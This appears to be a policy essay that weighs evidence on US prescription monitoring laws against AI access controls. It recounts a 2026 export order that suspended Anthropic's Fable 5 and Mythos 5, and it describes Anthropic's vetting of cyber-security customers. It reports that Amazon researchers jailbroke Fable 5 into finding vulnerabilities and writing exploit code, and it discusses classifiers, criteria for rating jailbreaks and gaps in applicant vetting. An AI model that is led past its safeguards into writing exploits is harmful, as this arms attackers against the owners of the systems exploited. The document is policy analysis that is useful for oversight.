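The laws vary widely. Louisiana's early version covered only pain clinics. Nevada, Delaware and Ohio required a search only if the doctor suspected something, while Kentucky and New York required one for nearly every opioid prescription. By 2019, 40 states required searches in at least some circumstances, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*.

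### Comparing states

*Trends in Opioid Prescribing Following Pennsylvania Statewide Implementation* reports that the quantity of opioids prescribed in Pennsylvania fell by 33 percent after the state's prescription monitoring programme began. Prescribing was also falling across the country at the time, so the drop doesn't show that the programme caused it.

Most of the better studies therefore compare states that adopted a law with states that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of opioid patients who get prescriptions from five or more doctors falls from 30 to 20 per 1,000 after one state adopts a must-access law, and from 30 to 25 over the same period in a state without the law. The second state shows roughly what would have happened anyway, so the law's estimated effect is a fall of 5 per 1,000, not 10.

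This comparison works only if the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the first state's number was already falling faster, the comparison exaggerates the effect. It also exaggerates the effect if the state passes another law at the same time, as Kentucky did when it tightened its rules on pain clinics.

Patients can also distort the comparison by crossing state borders. Avilova (2021), in *Regulation attenuation*, points out that because states adopted programmes at different times, patients could avoid monitoring by going to a state without one. Suppose two in every 1,000 patients in the example do this, and researchers count them where they get treatment. The first state's number falls to 18 and the second's falls only to 27, so the estimated effect rises from 5 to 9 solely because patients moved.

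### Optional and compulsory databases

Buchmueller and Carey studied a random 5 percent of patients in the drug programme of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans, from 2007 to 2013. The sample included about 950,000 people in each half-year. In that period, 17 states started prescription monitoring programmes without requiring doctors to search them. Ten states introduced must-access laws, which do require a search, usually for a database they already had.

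The optional programmes didn't reduce any measure of misuse. The must-access laws had these effects:

| Measure among Medicare patients | Change after a must-access law |
|---|---|
| Share of all patients who took any opioid | Down 2.4% |
| Share of opioid users with overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | Down 6% |
| Share who got opioids from five or more prescribers | Down 8% |
| Share who used five or more pharmacies | Down 16% |
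| Share with a very high average daily dose | No change |
| Opioid poisonings | No statistically significant change |

Only 2.3 percent of opioid users had five or more prescribers in a half-year, so an 8 percent fall in that share means about two fewer people in every 1,000 users. A database that reveals visits to several doctors also doesn't identify everyone at risk. A third of the patients who received more than seven months' supply in six months got it all from one prescriber.

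Several checks support the conclusion that the laws caused these changes. Before the laws, misuse had generally followed similar trends in both groups of states. Dropping any one state hardly changed the results, and the laws had no effect on prescriptions for statins and antidepressants, which people rarely misuse. Laws that required a search for every patient reduced excessive quantities more than laws that required one only when the doctor was suspicious. Similarly, Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that only the broadest laws reduced opioid prescribing after visits to emergency departments.

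Patients did find ways around the laws. They got more of their opioids from out-of-state prescribers, though this result was only weakly significant.

Studies disagree somewhat about optional databases. *Geographic Spillover Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)* (2021) concludes that electronic databases reduced opioid sales and overdose deaths even without a mandate. Kaestner and Ziedan (2019), in *Mortality and Socioeconomic Consequences of Prescription Opioids*, found that "modern" programmes cut sales by 5 to 20 percent. Sales cover all patients, whereas Buchmueller and Carey looked mostly at extreme use in Medicare, so both results could be right. But a database that few doctors opened seems unlikely to have changed much by informing them.

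### Hassle and information

A must-access law gives doctors information but also makes prescribing more work. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022) separated the two effects in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, using insurance claims from 16 million emergency department visits in Kentucky and other states. Emergency patients generally can't choose their doctor, so a change in prescribing mostly reflects doctors' decisions rather than patients seeking out more generous prescribers.

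After Kentucky's law took effect, the share of these patients who received an opioid fell by about 20 percent. But the share was also falling elsewhere, and it had been falling faster in Kentucky even before the law. In a comparison with 34 states without a mandate, adjusted for Kentucky's existing trend, the law reduced the share by 2.3 percentage points, or about 9 percent. Without that adjustment, the estimate would have been about twice as large.

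Alpert and her co-authors then separated patients who had received an opioid in the previous six months from those who hadn't. A search on someone in the second group gives a doctor no reason to refuse, so they attributed any fall in that group's prescriptions to the hassle of searching.

| Emergency patients | Fall in the share who received an opioid | As a proportion |
|---|---|---|
| No opioid in the past six months | 1.5 points | 6.8% |
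| At least one opioid in the past six months | 3.5 points | 10.6% |
| Opioids from three or more prescribers or pharmacies | Almost 9 points | 20% |
| Conditions that usually need an opioid, such as fractures | No significant fall | |
| Conditions that usually don't, such as low back pain | 6 points | 16% |

About 620 of every 1,000 patients had no recent opioid, so the law prevented roughly nine prescriptions in that group and 13 among the other 380. Information accounts for about seven of those 13, or roughly a third of all the prescriptions prevented. The paper's exact split is 31 percent for information and 69 percent for hassle.

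The split assumes that hassle deters doctors equally from prescribing to both groups of patients with similar complaints. It also counts as hassle any caution doctors felt because the law reminded them that the state was watching. The paper expects this effect to be small, since the database had existed for years.

The hassle seems to have had a useful effect, because doctors still checked the database when treating patients with broken bones but did not prescribe opioids to many with back pain. However, the study could clearly classify only about a fifth of visits as suitable or unsuitable for opioids. The paper warns that building the database into medical records software might weaken the law by making searches easier, but it also cites a 2021 study by Wang that linked such integration to fewer opioid deaths.

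### Patients in pain and doctors' time

Insurance claims don't record pain, so the Kentucky study can't show whether patients who left without an opioid were in more pain as a result. Those patients were slightly healthier a year later by the available measures, such as return visits to the emergency department.

Some results for cancer patients are reassuring. Buchmueller and Carey found that must-access laws raised the share who got large quantities of opioids, perhaps because doctors felt safer prescribing them once they had ruled out misuse. Poisonings among these patients also fell.

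Other patients may have done worse. *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 paper, warns that monitoring can strain trust between patients and doctors and lead to untreated pain. Alpert and her co-authors cite evidence that some Kentucky doctors who rarely prescribed opioids stopped altogether when they had to register, so their patients would have had to find another prescriber. The burden may also be uneven. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which mandates cut opioid dispensing more for Black patients than for white ones, although Black patients nationally had lower rates of non-medical use.

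Kentucky prescribers went from under 100,000 searches a month to more than 350,000. None of these studies measured how long a search takes, but at three minutes each, the extra 250,000 would take 12,500 hours a month, the work of about 80 full-time staff in one medium-sized state. Kentucky lets doctors delegate the searches, which lowers the cost but still takes staff time. However, fewer patients visited new doctors in search of pills. Buchmueller and Carey estimated that a must-access law in every state would save Medicare $174 million on such visits every six months.

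### Paper forms and the launch of OxyContin

The most striking evidence on prescribing rules comes from a much older paperwork requirement. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy each for the doctor, the pharmacy and the state.

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, found that OxyContin distribution in these states was about half the level elsewhere in the years after its launch. The five states had higher overdose death rates than the others before 1996 but lower ones soon afterwards, and their deaths grew more slowly for the next twenty years. According to Penn LDI's summary, *Opioid Prescriptions Can Lead to Misuse and Poor Job Performance*, the other states would have had 45 percent fewer opioid overdose deaths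 in an average year between 1996 and 2017 if their initial exposure to the drug had been as low.

Five states are a small group and may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the reversal soon after the launch makes that explanation less likely. The rule requiring the forms was already in force, and it affected both how often doctors prescribed the drug and how hard Purdue, its maker, marketed it. NBER's *Tighter Prescription Regulations Limited the Rise of Opioid Use* describes how the forms shaped the company's marketing strategy.

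### Harder pills and heroin

Most must-access laws took effect after many people had already become dependent on opioids. These people could switch to illegal drugs if a doctor refused to prescribe opioids.

Researchers had seen such switching after August 2010, when Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that is harder to crush. The change happened everywhere at once, so researchers compared places where many people had misused the drug with places where few had. Evans, Lieber and Power concluded in 2019 that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, and rose most where heroin was already available and opioid use was high. They estimated that there was one additional heroin death for each opioid death the change prevented.

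*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) disputes that the new pill caused the rise in heroin use. It adds sales of generic oxycodone, which earlier studies had left out, and finds that OxyContin users moved mainly to those tablets, with no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths. Like the earlier account, it did not find that the new pill reduced total deaths. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues, 2022) adds the accounts of people who moved from pills to heroin or fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, and examines tamper-resistant pills among other policies.

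Must-access laws seem to have had a similar effect. *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic* (Kim, 2021) linked them to a shift towards heroin. *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (KC, Kim and Liu, 2022) found that mandates cut opioid prescriptions by 6.1 percent and raised heroin deaths by 50.1 percent. Heroin deaths rose from a much smaller base, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking* (2025) found the same pattern in violence between partners, where total incidents fell after mandates but incidents involving heroin rose.

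Grecu, Dave and Saffer (2019), in *Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse*, found that mandates to use monitoring programs reduced opioid abuse without pushing people towards cocaine or marijuana.

A large fall in misuse may not reduce deaths if a small share of people switch to a more dangerous drug. Suppose 1,000 people misuse pills and 1 percent of them die each year. A law cuts off their supply, 800 stop, and 200 switch to a drug that kills 5 percent of its users each year. Ten people die each year both before and after the law, although misuse has fallen by four-fifths.

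### Deaths

Studies of overdose deaths conflict much more than studies of prescribing. *Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality* compared states between 1999 and 2008, when searching the programmes' databases was mostly optional. After a programme started, overdose deaths were lower in three states, higher in 17 and not significantly different in 11. States with worsening problems may have been quicker to start programmes, so the higher deaths in those 17 states are weak evidence that the programmes caused harm.

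Reviews of the literature up to 2018 were also inconclusive. Fink and colleagues found low-strength evidence in 2018 that monitoring programmes reduced fatal overdoses, but three of the six studies they reviewed on heroin overdoses found an increase. *The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms*, a 2019 review, found no significant link between the programmes and fatal overdoses once studies had adjusted for other factors. Kaestner and Ziedan found that lower opioid sales generally didn't bring a significant change in mortality.

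Later studies partly resolve this conflict by separating deaths by drug. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from natural opioids, which include most prescription painkillers, fell after states tightened supply, while deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine rose. Tightening supply can therefore appear beneficial in studies that count only prescription-opioid deaths and harmful in those that count all overdose deaths.

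The most recent large study, by Joshi and colleagues, examined deaths in 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020, as the number of states with mandates grew from two to 36. Mandates were associated with 15 percent more opioid deaths overall, with increases of 14 percent among white people, 23 percent among Black people and 32 percent among Hispanic people. Deaths from prescription-type opioids didn't change significantly overall, but rose among Black and Hispanic people.

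Fentanyl makes these figures hard to interpret. Overdose deaths doubled in those years as it spread, and it reached some regions well before others. The researchers allowed each county its own trend over time, but that only partly corrects for a sudden new supply. If fentanyl arrived in some states soon after their mandates, the estimates would attribute some of the deaths it caused to the mandates. The evidence that some people switched to illegal drugs is strong, since it comes from several methods and drugs, but the amount of switching is uncertain. Late mandates are less likely to have caused a large fall in total deaths, because few of the broader studies found one.

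Buchmueller and Carey's result on poisonings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study had so few cases that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. About 0.2 percent of opioid users in their sample, or roughly 530 people nationwide, had a poisoning in a given half-year.

### Shared records of AI misuse

AI companies could build a shared register, similar to prescription databases, of customers they have cut off for dangerous requests. Prescription databases did little when doctors could choose whether to check them, because few did. This suggests that AI companies should be required to check the register and contribute to it.

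A company could check it automatically whenever somebody opens an account, at almost no cost. But an automatic check would remove the hassle that caused most of the fall in prescribing in Kentucky, so the smaller effect of information is a better guide to what such a check would do. That effect was at least well targeted, since prescribing fell most for patients who had already used several doctors or pharmacies.

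The register would be only as good as the companies' knowledge of who their customers are. Pharmacies dispense to a named patient, but someone can often open an AI account with a new email address. A company outside the register, perhaps in another country, would leave a gap in the records, as a neighbouring state without a prescription database does. A customer who switched to an open-weight model at home would leave no records, just as a patient's heroin purchases don't appear in the prescription database.

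Logs of AI conversations also reveal far more than a list of prescriptions does. In 1977 the US Supreme Court upheld New York's central file of patients who received certain drugs, but that file contained only a few facts about each sale. Companies could limit the intrusion by sharing only the reason for a ban and the evidence needed to judge it.

If every company automatically accepted the others' decisions, mistakes would spread along with correct records. In the earlier example of a million applicants, the 19,998 honest people the gate wrongly refused would lose access to AI services everywhere. Customers would need a way to correct errors in their records.

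Researchers can't use the opioid studies to predict how many refused AI users would find a substitute. People who depend on a drug need it every day and will accept a dangerous replacement. Somebody who asked an AI model a forbidden question out of curiosity may give up, though a determined attacker might not. Researchers also couldn't measure a register's effect on catastrophic misuse, which is so rare that even a very effective register would make no visible difference in the statistics.

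They could measure how many banned customers reappear at other companies, as long as companies joined the register at different times. If all of them joined on the same day, there would be no comparison group, and the register's effect would be as hard to isolate as that of Pennsylvania's programme.

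## The June 2026 export licence order on two AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required an export licence for two AI models that customers were already using. Anthropic and its cloud partners ran the models on their own servers, so Anthropic could withdraw them worldwide in one evening, which no exporter of rifles or chips can do. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

### The executive order of 2 June

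Ten days before the restrictions began, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

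The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later section preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. The Commerce Department could already require export licences, so its action ten days later didn't strictly breach the order, although a developer who read the disclaimer would hardly have expected it.

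### Shutdown within hours

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public, with strong safeguards against using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of their report.

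On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, quotes the letter. Lutnick required a licence before any export of the two models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. In export law a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered a French engineer in Boston on a temporary visa, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

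The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
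|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government published no technical evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, carries out such assessments. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights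 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration also maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An official who learned of one bypass three days after launch could reasonably worry that someone would extend it to more dangerous tasks.

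Anthropic replied that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. It said every model it tested, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that's right, anyone who wanted this help could have got it from other models throughout the 18 days. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and it tested only the technique that Amazon reported.

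The public record does not show whether the shutdown prevented any misuse. That depends on how many people were close to misusing Fable 5 and how many of them could have switched to an equally helpful model, and nobody knows either number. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no worrying jailbreak that had led to harm, but the model had been public for only three days, and successful attackers rarely disclose what they did.

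Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so it could have counted how many users tried the reported technique before the shutdown. Neither of its statements includes a count.

### The burden on lawful users

The harms were much easier to see. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom lost access because of what a few might do. Customers who were US citizens in the United States lost access too, although the letter didn't restrict them. So did the Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Allied governments were also affected, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes European officials' frustration at depending on decisions in Washington.

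The order affected deployers such as Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, explains that the company is American but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Even if Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users that evening, the order would still have cut off those developers.

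A control at the developer is therefore thorough but crude. The order reached every product built on the two models without anyone having to supervise the deployers, and no careless deployer could undermine it. But the developer knew too little about users to separate foreigners from Americans, and the deployers, who knew more, had no part in the decision. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider internal checks on users' nationality. If companies built such checks, a future order might shut out only foreigners, which would disrupt Americans less. But every user would have to prove their status, even if the government never issued another order.

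### The terms of the models' return

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", more than 100 US companies and government agencies, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model, so the government was relying on each employer to know its own staff. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

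US officials seem to have had a separate concern from the jailbreak, which was Anthropic's choice of partners. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners whose links to China were too close, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The order gave officials a chance to change which partners had access.

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying a licence was "no longer required". According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing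 power for joint research.

Both letters removed the licence requirement for some or all users rather than granting licences. The terms of the deal are therefore not licence conditions, which an agency would normally write down and a company could contest. The government can probably enforce them mainly through the prospect of another letter imposing a licence requirement.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The shutdown thus closed a gap that Anthropic considered minor, but lawful users lost access for a time and were left with more of their harmless requests being flagged. Anthropic might have built the classifier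 without an order, perhaps more slowly, while the models stayed available.

The company then started drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could learn the technique

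By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. Such a scale would at least give officials and companies something specific to debate. In June they had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, a rule against helping foreign military intelligence, lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

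Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends is-informed letters about chips and chip-making equipment. These letters typically concern sales to particular buyers in China and often precede a public rule, but the Anthropic letter covered every foreigner in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the risk from foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against all countries and all uses.

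The letter also depended on the "deemed export" rule. Under US regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For instance, a company in Texas that shows controlled engineering plans to an Indian employee has exported them to India.

The Anthropic case depends on what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with Fable 5 probably isn't one, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to the technology behind it. The bureau's long-standing opinion that remote computing isn't an export also supports this argument. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely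 relied on that opinion and that it was still on the bureau's website in June.

The government could answer that remote access to an AI model can give away more than access to ordinary software, because someone can train a rival model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering machine-readable object code. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat one.

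The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop another controlled item. A detailed exploit might qualify. This would avoid the dispute about releases, since a user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not dangerous answers, and didn't name any controlled item that such answers would help to make.

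Other laws fit no better. The president's emergency economic powers, which the Treasury uses for sanctions, cover services more broadly than export controls do, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using these powers to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers might well count as such. The Commerce Department could also have put the models on its public list of controlled items, but the category meant for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had abandoned in 2025. Mayer Brown suggests adding a temporary category to the same list, so that every developer would at least know what technical threshold concerned the government.

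Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the underlying difficulty to the assumption in export controls that a good moves from one country to another. A hosted model stays in place, and only its abilities cross the border. If governments control access instead, companies have to monitor users, judge their intentions and step in when they suspect misuse. Reddie doubts that firms with strong commercial incentives can be relied on to do this in the public interest.

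### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, that no existing export category covered access to a hosted model, and that the models' output was protected informational material. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

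Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that other companies building on American AI still face the same threat.

No court has therefore decided in this case whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. The government can send another letter on the same theory, and a company that receives one must either comply at once or risk criminal penalties to test that theory. Anthropic complied, although it disagreed with the decision.

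### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day the government partly relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. No order required it to do so, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". Officials approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

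The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. The Next Web reported that the tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework itself isn't. There is some justification for keeping the tests secret, since publishing them could show hackers what the NSA considers most dangerous. Secrecy is harder to justify for rules about who has to do what. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies that met officials at the White House agreed to the arrangement.

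Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which makes practical sense for a system that works through a company's control of access. But a check before release matters most for open models, since a later letter could not recall them.

A left-right coalition asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A new company that can't see the rules may not know when it needs a review, while its larger rivals can plan for one. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing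 models with foreign governments. In early December, Hashim and colleagues still treated government approval before release as the administration's current practice.

### Licensing in practice

The June letter explicitly required a licence, but whether the arrangement since then amounts to licensing is disputed. The administration calls the framework voluntary, and no law requires a developer to submit a model. A licence here means permission that a company must obtain and that the authority can refuse. But Kessler came close to describing one in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process.

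The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this "de facto licensing". It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to officials having unchecked power. They could, for instance, secretly name one political party a trusted partner and not the other before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The think tank doesn't claim that either has happened.

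The libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion, although it opposes prior approval for AI even when Congress creates it, because agencies can favour established firms and punish disfavoured ones. It considers the current arrangement worse than formal licensing in some ways, since a formal regulator has to follow a statute, give public reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic instead got its models back through private talks. Cato wants Congress to set narrow rules that apply only to significant risks.

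In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the department whether it had completed the interagency and public notice steps that the 2018 Act sets for emerging technologies, whether it had tested comparable models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Kessler later told the House committee that is-informed letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do.

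Kessler's position has some merit. If a model could help a hostile army break into power grids, a government would want to act within days, and public rulemaking takes months. He also told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the other departments' review also provides expertise, and a government that acts without it is more likely to misjudge a borderline jailbreak.

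Most of the critics want the government to have a lawful power to block models. Anthropic objected to the letter but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Some of the bills in Congress would create a similar power. Supporters of such a power disagree with Cato about how much the government should be able to stop, but both agree that officials should have to state a standard and defend their decision.

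Suspicion of the administration's motives makes this more pressing. The Pentagon had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic since February and had designated the company a "supply chain risk". On 28 August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California had found the designation "unlawful retaliation". The ruling concerned a different department and a different power, so it doesn't show that the June letter was also retaliation. But it came about six months after the designation, while the export restrictions lasted only 18 days. A judge can issue a temporary injunction sooner, but a company facing a short order can't count on getting one, so requiring the government to give reasons at the start would protect the company better than a right to sue afterwards.

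## Access checks in operation for AI services

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running programmes that check a customer's identity and work before giving them a model with fewer restrictions. These programmes are the nearest thing AI has to a user's licence. They resemble the credentials Wybitul proposed, but unlock a whole field of work rather than particular answers. In China, the state runs the main check, reviewing a service before the public can use it.

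### How a security team qualifies for Mythos

Anthropic's scheme began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June the company added 150 more, in sectors such as power, water and health care, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A separate programme loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the merger of the two in October. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the rules for each of the new programme's three tiers.

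| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Attacking systems, with the owner's permission, to test them | The same for power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
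| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but slower at present | None |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

An individual proves their identity with a physical passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model, and declare that they follow certain security practices, such as replacing their access keys at least every seven days.

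Applicants for Defense Access describe their work, but Anthropic verifies only their identity, so a dishonest applicant could invent the description. Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove what they do. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation, membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or public credit for a recently discovered software flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

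Anthropic also requires red teams to declare that they run background checks on staff, use only devices the organisation controls, and restrict outgoing network connections. Its guide doesn't mention inspections. In that respect the declaration is like an end-use certificate, which binds honest applicants but does little to help the supplier identify dishonest ones.

Applicants for the Specialized tier have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain which tasks the Red Team tier still blocks. Running a power company does not qualify an applicant by itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. If all 200 or so did and each filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access, few enough for a licensing authority to identify individually.

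A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. If a fraudulent applicant had a 5 percent chance of approval each time and the attempts were independent, a year of weekly applications would give a 93 percent chance of at least one approval. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because the applicant has to show an identity document each time and Anthropic can see the earlier refusals. The protection therefore depends on how many identities the applicant can obtain.

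### Monitoring and withdrawal

Checks continue after approval. Members generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse, and the default period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Software flags suspicious activity, and people review it. The programme is mostly unavailable through Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock can't yet support that human review.

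As an exception, organisations whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from retaining any of their data can keep those agreements when they join. Anthropic is building a system that would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, Anthropic will have the fewest records of use for some of the customers it restricts least.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation on the company's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until the number falls. Approval leaves Anthropic's general usage policy and its biology safeguards in force, so a verified hacker gets no extra help with biological viruses.

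### Passing access on to customers

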